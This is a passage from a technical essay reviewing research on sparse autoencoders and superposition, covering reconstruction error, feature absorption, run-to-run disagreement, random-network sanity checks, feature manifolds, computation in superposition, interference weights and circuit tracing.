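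The error isn't all noise. Engels and colleagues could predict part of it from the original activations with a linear formula, with an *R*² averaged over the coordinates of 0.15 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect prediction. This predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed about the same size. They could also predict how large the error would be on a given token, and larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same text as smaller ones.

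The error may have other sources. The original sparsity penalty makes latent activations too low, dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, and rare features may occur too seldom to get their own latents. Researchers have partly solved the first two problems. More data and larger dictionaries should reduce the third, though perhaps only slowly. Feature manifolds may also add to the error.

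The percentage of unexplained variance also doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior is missing. The direction that attracted 593 latents had a large variance and almost no effect on the output. A component with little variance can also have a large effect. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split each of a model's vectors for various concepts into two parts. The first part was a combination of a few directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, and accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they replaced it with the same part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder did this in only 5%. They did not test whether sparse autoencoders capture the smaller part, but a dictionary could explain 90% of the variance and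 still miss it.

### How much of the model survives?

A more direct test is to replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the damage with that of deleting the activations. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, deleting the activations raises it to 13, and inserting the reconstruction raises it to 3. The dictionary has recovered 10 of the 11 units of added loss, or 91%, even though a language model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2.

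A fairer method is to ask how much training compute a model would need to be as good as the damaged one. Language models improve with compute along fairly regular curves. As an illustration, suppose that a family of models follows

loss = 1.7 + 0.3 *c*^(−0.15)

where *c* is training compute as a fraction of the original model's. The constants are invented, but the shape is close to that of published scaling laws. The original model has *c* = 1 and a loss of 2. If inserting a dictionary raises the loss to 2.1, we solve 0.3 *c*^(−0.15) = 0.4 and get *c* = 0.15. The damaged model is as good as one trained with 15% of the compute, although the loss rose by only 5%.

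| Loss with the dictionary inserted | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 2.1 | 99.1% | 15% |
| 2.2 | 98.2% | 3% |
| 3.0 | 90.9% | 0.006% |

A good model is already on the flat part of its loss curve, where each further improvement takes a great deal of compute, so even a small increase in loss is equivalent to training with much less compute. By this measure, the same dictionary error would cancel out more compute in a better model.

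By this measure, the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 kept about 10% of the original compute, the best result that critics of the method knew of in 2024. Informal estimates at the time put most other dictionaries at 1% to 10%, or lower. These figures are for a dictionary inserted at one layer. To study how features interact across a model, researchers need dictionaries at many layers, and their errors can add up.

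The conversion is approximate, partly because it is sensitive to the shape of the curve. If the lowest possible loss in the example were 1.5 instead of 1.7, a loss of 2.1 would correspond to about 30% of the compute instead of 15%. A large model with a damaged layer also differs from a small model, since it may retain much that the small one never learned. Still, the measure shows that recovering 99% of the loss doesn't mean a dictionary has captured 99% of the model.

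The invented curve also gives a rough way to compare dictionaries with neurons. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they tested, the loss rose by 2.9%. On the curve, that corresponds to about 31% of the original compute, even though they removed neurons in every layer at once. This isn't a fair comparison, because the models are different and the curve is imaginary. Still, by this test, keeping a small share of the neurons does not look worse than using a very large dictionary. Perfect reconstruction would not be enough for either approach, since keeping all the neurons reconstructs the model exactly without explaining it.

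### The bet against small improvements

Some researchers doubted early on that modest changes to sparse autoencoders would be enough. In 2024, responding to a research agenda based on them, one critic offered to bet that "mild tweaks" to the method would not let people write short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components. The critic thought sparse autoencoders probably improved on earlier methods in some cases, but worried that many people believed the field was much further along than its results showed. The critic also gave about a 5% chance that models would be fully reverse-engineered before AI greatly sped up the research.

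So far the critic appears to be winning the bet. On the example curve, a dictionary can raise the loss by at most 0.013 to keep 75% of the compute, while one that keeps 10% raises it by about 0.12. Better designs have narrowed such gaps but not closed them. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which a dictionary trained end to end raised the loss by less than 45% as much as an ordinary dictionary with the same number of active latents. With the same improvement, the GPT-4 dictionary would keep roughly a third of the compute. The bet also covers explanations in words, which lose further accuracy because a description never predicts a latent's activity perfectly.

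The agenda's defenders reasonably replied that the necessary accuracy depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to detect deception might need to explain only the tiny part of the network that carries it out, perhaps 0.0001%. A dictionary with a large overall error could then be good enough, as long as the error doesn't fall on that part. But it is hard to know in advance whether it will. When researchers built circuits out of latents in a small model, they had to include the reconstruction error as an unexplained component, and removing it severely disrupted the model.

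## Do the extracted features belong to the network or to the method?

The features that sparse autoencoders extract belong partly to the network and partly to the method. A dictionary picks up real structure in the network, but how it divides that structure into latents depends on the training objective, the dictionary's size and the random starting point. This dependence matters more than the remaining reconstruction error for whether superposition is now an engineering problem. More computing power improves a dictionary that is too small or poorly trained, but if the dictionary with the lowest possible loss has the wrong units, it only brings training closer to those units.

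The loss has two terms, reconstruction error and sparsity, and neither refers to the units the network uses. A dictionary can do well on both without consisting of the network's true features, although researchers had hoped otherwise. This can happen in several ways, some of which are unrelated to superposition.

### How the sparsity penalty splits and absorbs features

When a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B that has one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". The split is harmless if the network makes the same distinction, and someone who wants a single "starts with L" detector can add the two latents.

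But splitting also happens when the data has no finer features to find. Makelov and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Shi and colleagues describe, generated data from two round clusters in a 100-dimensional space, so it had exactly two features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight they tried up to about 7. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so more data would not change the result. Finer latents in a larger dictionary are therefore not evidence that the network makes finer distinctions.

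Feature absorption is a more serious problem. It occurs when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose that the network represents "starts with S" along *v*₁ and "is the word *short*" along *v*₂, that the two directions are perpendicular, and that both features have strength 1. The activations are *v*₁ on "sun" and *v*₁ + *v*₂ on "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words exactly:

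| Word | Accurate dictionary | Total strength | Absorbing dictionary | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | "starts with S" at 1 | 1 | "starts with S" at 1 | 1 |
| "short" | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 | "short" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the absorbing dictionary, the direction of the "short" latent is (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/√2, which already includes the "starts with S" direction, *v*₁. The encoder for "starts with S" is *v*₁ − *v*₂, which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty on "short" is 29% lower. If the penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths, it falls by half. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short".

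This example involves no superposition, because the two directions are perpendicular. The penalty meant to undo superposition causes the error by itself.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature appeared only alongside another, the autoencoder absorbed the more general of the two and still recovered the unrelated features.

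They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they trained a linear probe to detect tokens that start with it, but no dictionary's latents matched the probes. In one dictionary, the main "starts with S" latent had an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines missed and false detections, with a maximum of 1), but it did not fire on "short". A latent for that word fired instead. This latent's overlap with the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

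Shi and colleagues report that removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores from which it computes probabilities), while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the latent, the effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the latent had absorbed the information the model uses for spelling.

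In some dictionaries, absorption affected an average of about 35% of the tokens that the probe identified correctly. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. The rates depend on hand-chosen thresholds, cover only first letters, and cannot be measured in the last third of the model, where the letter information has already moved to another token. They may also be too low, since the method counts only cases where a single latent takes over.

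First letters are trivial, but many important properties also have special cases. A latent for deception could fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent. Someone who checked the deception latent's strongest activations would find them all correct and have no reason to suspect that it misses any cases.

Choosing a smaller dictionary doesn't solve this, because a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features tends to merge features that occur together, which researchers call hedging. The number of active latents also matters. Shi and colleagues cite findings that allowing too few active latents produces mixtures of correlated features, that allowing too many produces other meaningless mixtures, and that many published dictionaries allow too few.

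### Different runs find different latents

If a network has one true set of features and the method finds it, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should contain the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, they paired the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one, using an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity between partners. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

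By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. In a comparison of nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were hard to interpret, but some were not. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted when the latent fired with a score of 0.865. The most similar latent in another run fired on fragments of words. Any single run therefore misses some features that people could understand.

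Training for longer increased the overlap, which is encouraging for the engineering view. But larger dictionaries overlapped less, even though they had lower reconstruction error. The newer TopK design also agreed less across runs than the original design, which penalizes total activation strength. Overlap also depends heavily on the setting. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of the latents in one dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in another.

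Dictionaries can also agree because they share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed, which may explain part of the similarity between latents in different layers.

The disagreement looks less arbitrary in a later study. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable latents had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but they occupied much the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run.

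Two training runs can find different directions that span the same plane. If activations spread evenly in all directions across a plane, any two perpendicular directions describe them equally well, so which pair training finds depends on the random initialization. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered such a subspace, but not the individual features in it, from an artificial dataset whose true features they knew.

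This makes seed dependence less of a problem for explaining a model's ordinary behaviour. It helps less with supporting a safety claim, because a feature that matters only in a rare situation would have little average effect and could easily be among the unstable latents.

### Which size of dictionary is right?

Leask and colleagues asked whether latents are "canonical units", meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. To test completeness, they moved latents from a large dictionary into a smaller one for the same activations. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Adding all of them reduced the squared error by about 10%.

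Many latents in a larger dictionary are compounds of simpler parts, so enlarging a dictionary does more than add what the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues treated the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary as data and trained a second sparse autoencoder on them, with 2,304 latents. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its latents for each one. Chanin and colleagues cite related work in which an "Einstein" latent broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

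The sparsity penalty favours such compounds for the same reason it favours absorption, because one "Einstein" latent incurs a smaller penalty than three general ones. Decomposing that latent doesn't prove that the network lacks an "Einstein" feature. The second autoencoder reconstructed only the directions of the first one's latents, and nobody tested whether the network uses the parts separately. But if the small dictionary is incomplete and the large one contains compounds, making dictionaries larger will not be enough to find the right units.

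### Do the tests notice when nothing was learned?

Researchers usually defend a dictionary by its scores for reconstruction and for how well people or language models can describe its latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what those scores mean by training sparse autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several randomized versions:

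- one with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- one randomized in the same way except for its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave a token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge where each latent fired. For the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and randomized versions, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated trained from random networks in their one-layer model.

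The latents themselves differed between the trained and randomized models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the randomized models it stayed lower, and latents tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens. A latent that fires on the word *the* is easy to describe, and the description may be perfectly accurate, but such a latent can appear in a network that has had no training.

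Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If the activations are *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of features, a random matrix *W* turns them into *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but not the sparse list. The second is that random layers make their inputs sparser. Word vectors and random data with no sparse structure both became easier to reconstruct from a few latents after passing through a small random network. Heap and colleagues found some support for both in toy models and did not decide between them.

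Training the network makes a large difference when researchers know what the dictionary should find. In a study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), which Shi and colleagues review, the best dictionaries reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a random network. Their coverage, which measures how well single latents detect individual board properties, was 0.48, compared with 0.11. Linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98 on both tests. The dictionaries detected what the network had learned about chess, but individual latents captured much less than the activations contained.

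### Random dictionaries and known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized the dictionary instead. One baseline froze the decoder directions at random values, another froze the encoder, and a third, "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. On Gemma 2 2B, the best baseline scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. On a test of whether one latent could detect a concept, the baseline scored 0.69 and full training 0.72. On a test of editing facts, the baseline scored 0.73 and full training 0.72.

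The soft-frozen latents had plenty of room to learn, so they are less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With the decoder completely frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58, compared with 0.85 for full training, and the editing score fell to around 0.6.

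The concept-detection result is harder to dismiss, because in one setting a fully frozen decoder and a trained one both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance. Shi and colleagues also describe a test of whether changing a few latents could control a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Trained dictionaries did much better than frozen ones on that test. Some evaluations can therefore distinguish trained dictionaries from frozen ones, though several of the standard ones barely do.

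Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

| Design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when some are much rarer |
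|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the second setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance while missing most features, because common features account for most of the activity. I calculate from the frequencies in the experiment that the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations. The dictionaries found almost only these features and missed the rare ones that a complete list would most need to include.

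This test may be harder than real activations. By the compressed-sensing rule, representing 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 100 dimensions if the unspecified constant is 1, which leaves no room to spare. The same rule gives about 980 for the Gemma dictionaries with 160 active latents, less than half the model's dimensions. In another respect the test may be easier, because real features have correlations and hierarchies that this data lacked. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equal-frequency version was solvable, so the other designs failed because of how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates dictionaries, and do not claim that sparse autoencoders cannot work.

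### When a feature is a curve

So far, the true features have been single directions, but the network sometimes seems to represent a property with several dimensions at once. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. A circle suits this property because Sunday leads back to Monday, and moving forward three days is three-sevenths of a turn from any starting day.

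There is some evidence that models use these circles. Shi and colleagues recount that in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of the activations in the circle's plane had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 small also has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clean circle doesn't prove that a model can compute with it. Each month may instead be a separate feature, with the months forming a ring because neighbouring ones occur in similar contexts. Compressing twelve correlated features produces a similar circle.

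If the circle is a single feature, a sparse autoencoder has no way to represent it as one. Suppose that the points on a circle of radius 1 are all equally likely, and that the latents' directions are evenly spaced around it. Four latents are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, with one for each end of the two axes. Adding more still reduces both the error when only one latent may fire and the penalty when several may:

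| Latents around the circle | Largest error with one active latent | Largest total strength for exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 1.001 |

The total strength falls because a point halfway between two axes needs two latents at 0.71 each, about 1.4 in total, while a single latent pointing straight at it needs only 1. The same reduction produces absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved a general version in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. When a feature fills a sphere in its subspace, adding another direction lowers the loss even if the dictionary can already reconstruct that subspace. The proof applies to a penalty on total strength, not to TopK.

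They have a second result that applies to any design that limits the number of active latents. Suppose a feature fills part of a *D*-dimensional subspace and the dictionary may use at most *k* latents for it, with *k* smaller than *D*. To keep the error below *ε*, the number of latents must grow at least in proportion to

(1/*ε*)^((*D* − *k*)/*k*)

With *k* = 1, halving the error doubles the minimum number of latents when *D* = 2 and multiplies it by 512 when *D* = 10. The problem disappears if *k* is at least *D*, because the dictionary can then use one latent per dimension. A thin curve in a ten-dimensional space also needs far fewer latents than a feature that fills the space.

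This affects how dictionaries scale, because latents used for a common curve are not available for rare features. Suppose a circle appears on 1% of tokens and each latent represents one point on it. With *N* latents on the circle, the average squared error is about π²/(3*N*²), so one more latent reduces it by about 2π²/(3*N*³). A new feature of strength 1 that occurs once in a million tokens gets a latent only when that would reduce the total error more than adding another latent to the circle, which happens once the circle has about 40 latents. For a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, the threshold is about 400.

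A few circles would therefore waste some capacity without stopping progress. Surfaces with more dimensions would be worse, because adding latents reduces the error more slowly. If the rare feature becomes a thousand times rarer, the circle takes up ten times as many latents before the feature gets one, but a ten-dimensional surface takes up about 300 times as many. A larger dictionary could then consist mostly of finer pieces of what the smaller one already covered. This alone doesn't explain why reconstruction error seems to level off above zero, since enough latents can cover a curve as accurately as you like.

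Real dictionaries do break curves into pieces. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five dictionary designs on Llama 3.1 8B, and Shi and colleagues summarize the results. Far more latents contributed to each curve than the curve had dimensions, and each latent responded mainly to a local stretch. On the curve for years, most dictionaries had separate latents for decades and for final digits. Each latent had a sensible description, but none described the curve. Checking which latents fired together helped to group them, because latents on the same curve didn't always have similar directions.

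### What better training can fix

New training methods have reduced absorption more clearly than any other failure. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the smallest nested part must reconstruct the activations by itself. Suppose this part has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". In the earlier example, the squared error on "short" is 2 if that latent doesn't fire and 1 if it does. The general latent therefore has to fire on its special cases, which removes the advantage of absorption.

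Matryoshka dictionaries led on five of *SAEBench*'s eight measures at 65,000 latents, although a later audit recommended against using two of the eight. Their nesting imposes a hierarchy whether or not the network has one. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka recovered 0.03% of the features in the artificial data where features were equally common and unrelated, and so had no hierarchy.

To capture curves, Dalili and Mahdavi replaced single latents with groups that each cover a subspace. Their autoencoder limits the number of active groups but lets the coordinates within an active group vary without a separate sparsity penalty. Another term discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. For months in Mistral 7B, two groups made the main contributions, compared with 12 latents in an ordinary dictionary, and one of them contained the whole ring in calendar order. Absorption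 also fell on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. With the same budget on GPT-2, the groups predicted members of a category from fewer coordinates than the ordinary dictionary did, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

This changes what counts as a feature, and it has already led to a method that people can scale and test. But it leaves open where one feature ends and the next begins. A plane could hold one circular feature or two unrelated ones, and the reconstruction error could be low in either case.

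Seed dependence falls in between. Longer training helps, and comparing subspaces may remove much of the apparent disagreement. Starting every run from the same seed would make the runs agree, but their features could still be wrong. Better optimization is least likely to settle how detailed the features should be. If "scientist", "physicist" and "Einstein" all give good reconstructions, researchers need another criterion for choosing among them, such as which ones the network uses separately in later layers. The standard loss does not include such a criterion.

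For many purposes, it may not matter whether the features belong to the network or to the method. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses. A latent that reliably detects a bug is useful even if another run would not have found it. But this isn't enough for the original safety plan, which needed to draw conclusions from a feature's absence from the list. When two runs on the same model share 30% of their latents, finding no latent for a dangerous behaviour in one of them is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

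## Does separating features also explain the computation?

Separating features does not by itself explain how a network computes with them. Even if a dictionary gave the same latents on every run, and each matched a feature the network uses, it would not show how those features arise from earlier ones. Superposition makes the computation harder to explain because a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons, and because overlapping directions create useless connections between features.

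### More functions than neurons

The simplest example of computing in superposition uses logical ANDs. If two features are each either present (1) or absent (0), their AND is 1 only when both are present, and one neuron can compute it as ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so computing every AND with one neuron per pair takes 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to do it with far fewer:

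1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of them are present.
2. To read the AND of a pair, average the activations of all the neurons that receive both features.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each has a 10% chance of receiving any given feature. About 100 neurons then receive both features of a given pair. If features 1 and 2 are the only ones present, the readings are:

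| Pair | Which of its neurons fire | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | all of them | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | those that also receive feature 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 and 4 | those that also receive both 1 and 2 | 0.01 |

A threshold of ½ separates the true AND from the false ones, and this method uses 2% of the neurons that the plain method needs. As with storage, it works only if few features are present at once. When six are present, the typical reading for a pair with only one feature present reaches ½. The neurons also can't be interpreted individually, since each receives about 100 features and contributes to about 4,950 ANDs.

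Hänni and colleagues proved that if each feature has its own input, the number of neurons can grow as slowly as a power of log *m*, where *m* is the number of features. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number grows roughly as √*m*. Both results assume a fixed error tolerance and a fixed limit on how many features are present, and both apply only when *m* is very large. Shi and colleagues point out that the first bound contains log⁸ *m*, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The plain method would need 500 billion neurons.

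Errors would build up if a network repeated this over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with layers that reduce the errors in the readings, and the required width rises to roughly *m*^(2/3). They give a proof sketch for this result.

They also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable without any training. This may explain why Marks could read arbitrary logical combinations of concepts from language models. The proof also shows how a feature can be readable even if the network doesn't use it.

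### How much computation fits

Adler and Shavit (2024) established a limit on such constructions in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider a network whose weights can be set to compute any list of *q* ANDs. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to tell the lists apart. The same *q* ANDs can be listed in *q*! orders, and distinguishing these orders takes about *q* log *q* bits.

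For a million ANDs, that comes to at least 18.5 million bits, or about 2.3 million weights of 8 bits each. A single square layer with that many weights has about 1,500 neurons. In general, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(*q* log *q*). Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that makes no errors and comes close to this limit when at most two inputs are present. A similar limit holds for networks that may make some errors.

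A network can store many more features than it can compute. Doubling the dimensions of a space squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold, but doubling the neurons in such a network only about quadruples the number of functions it can compute. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to list everything a network computes, because the length of the list depends on the number of weights and doesn't grow exponentially with the width.

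Hänni and colleagues compute about *m*²/2 ANDs with only √*m* neurons, fewer than Adler and Shavit's limit would seem to allow. They can do this because they always compute the same complete set of ANDs, so the weights don't have to specify which ones. A language model is probably closer to Adler and Shavit's case, because it has to learn particular facts and rules from its data. Neither result shows that training finds such solutions, and both concern yes-or-no features that are rarely present.

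### A toy model that changed its meaning

Evidence that training produces computation in superposition has been hard to get. One example is the small network in *Toy Models of Superposition* that computed absolute values. Another seemed to come from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), where a network with 50 neurons learned to apply the ReLU function to 100 sparse inputs. The obvious solution, computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest, gives an average error of 0.083 per feature, and the trained network did better. The paper called this "compressed computation" and said it might differ subtly from computation in superposition.

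Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The network represented its 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Because random directions overlap slightly, each output already contained small amounts of the other inputs, and the neurons could reduce the error by correcting for this. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task was equivalent to learning

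*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where the matrix *M* describes the unintended mixing. When they set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without it. The advantage came from the linear term *Mx*, so the result was not evidence that 50 neurons had computed 100 ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how the original network operates, and Shi and colleagues note that their curves come from single runs.

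Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both papers, then helped find a version that probably does compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the source of the mixing and penalized the fourth power of each error instead of its square, which makes large errors count for more relative to small ones. Suppose a network can either get one output wrong by 1 and another exactly right, or get both wrong by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, but the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so spreading the error now gives a lower loss.

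With squared errors, the network again computed half of the functions and ignored the others. With fourth powers, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. Each input activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another, the strongest output became the other input's in every case they tested. A network described by three numbers and the list of which neurons each input uses had a loss within 13% of the trained network's.

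This is a convincing account of one small network, but it also shows that computation in superposition can depend on the training objective, and language models are trained with neither squared-error nor fourth-power loss. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the AND task, whereas the theoretical constructions mostly rely on sparse weights, so even toy networks may not all use the same mechanism.

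### Connections that serve no purpose

To explain a computation, researchers need to know which earlier features cause each later one. If an earlier feature writes along the direction *v*ᵢ and a later feature reads along *r*ⱼ, the strength of their connection through the residual stream is

*U*ⱼᵢ = *r*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ

Researchers call this a virtual weight, because the network doesn't store it as a separate number. Two unrelated features still have a virtual weight between them if their directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these accidental connections interference weights.

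The pentagon from the earlier toy model shows why a perfect list of features doesn't remove the extra connections. That network should only pass each of its five features through unchanged, so the intended circuit has five connections, each of strength 1. The actual circuit has 25. Ten of the extra connections have strength 0.31 and the other ten have strength −0.81. Someone who knew all five directions exactly, but not the network's purpose, could easily conclude that most features suppress one another.

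Larger spaces have smaller overlaps but many more of them. If a later feature could receive input from 10 million earlier ones through 4,096 dimensions, chance alone would give it about 14,000 connections stronger than 0.05, positive or negative. A real connection of that strength could not be picked out by size.

Olah and colleagues looked for other signs that a connection is real. When they trained two toy networks from different random starts, the real connections were positive in both, but the interference weights in one did not predict those in the other. They also measured how much the error rises when they remove a connection, which directly tests whether it helps. But the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, so a billion features would have up to 10¹⁸ connections to test. Anthropic was already training dictionaries with tens of millions of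 features, and the team worried that it would eventually need billions. Scores that take less computation, such as those based on how often two features are active together, worked fairly well in the toy networks.

In 2023, Olah called superposition primarily an engineering problem. Two years later, he and his coauthors wrote that interference weights "may be the fundamental bottleneck" to explaining a model's circuits in general, though they describe the note as very preliminary. Overlapping directions still cause the problem, but a dictionary for each layer can't solve it.

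They think alignment research can probably ignore most interference weights, because training didn't create them for a purpose, but they say they are not fully convinced. The argument is more plausible for finding out whether a model has learned to deceive than for proving that it will never behave in a particular way. An accidental connection can still change the output, as the attacks on the toy networks showed.

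### Interference in a trained transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such connections in a real language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse substitute trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input. They then calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

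In one example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" favors the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, though other parts of the model normally outweigh it. A poor feature dictionary can't explain this, because the connection runs from an input token to an output token, and both sets of tokens are known exactly.

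Turner and colleagues ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. This worked much better than removing the smallest weights. The ranking did not fully separate useful connections from harmful ones, although the highest-ranked connections were helpful.

The larger difficulty was that so many connections were useful. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections reduced the loss on average, although some of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the connections, or around 8 million, which is almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that better filters won't make the circuit short enough to read, and that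 researchers need a different set of units.

The model was tiny, its transcoder had some polysemantic features, and its training stopped while the loss was still falling. A larger or better-trained model might have a simpler structure when described in the right units. Still, removing interference did not make this model readable, even though its single layer and known lists of input and output tokens made it unusually favorable for a complete analysis.

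### Tracing one prompt at a time

Anthropic's main way around interference has been to explain one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method on an 18-layer language model:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the residual stream at each layer and imitates the outputs of the MLP layers from there on. Putting it in place of the MLP layers produces a "replacement model" made of sparse features.
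2. Run the original model on a prompt and record where its attention layers look. Keep those attention patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the activations.
3. Add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as separate error terms.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to each active feature and to the output. Draw the results as an attribution graph.

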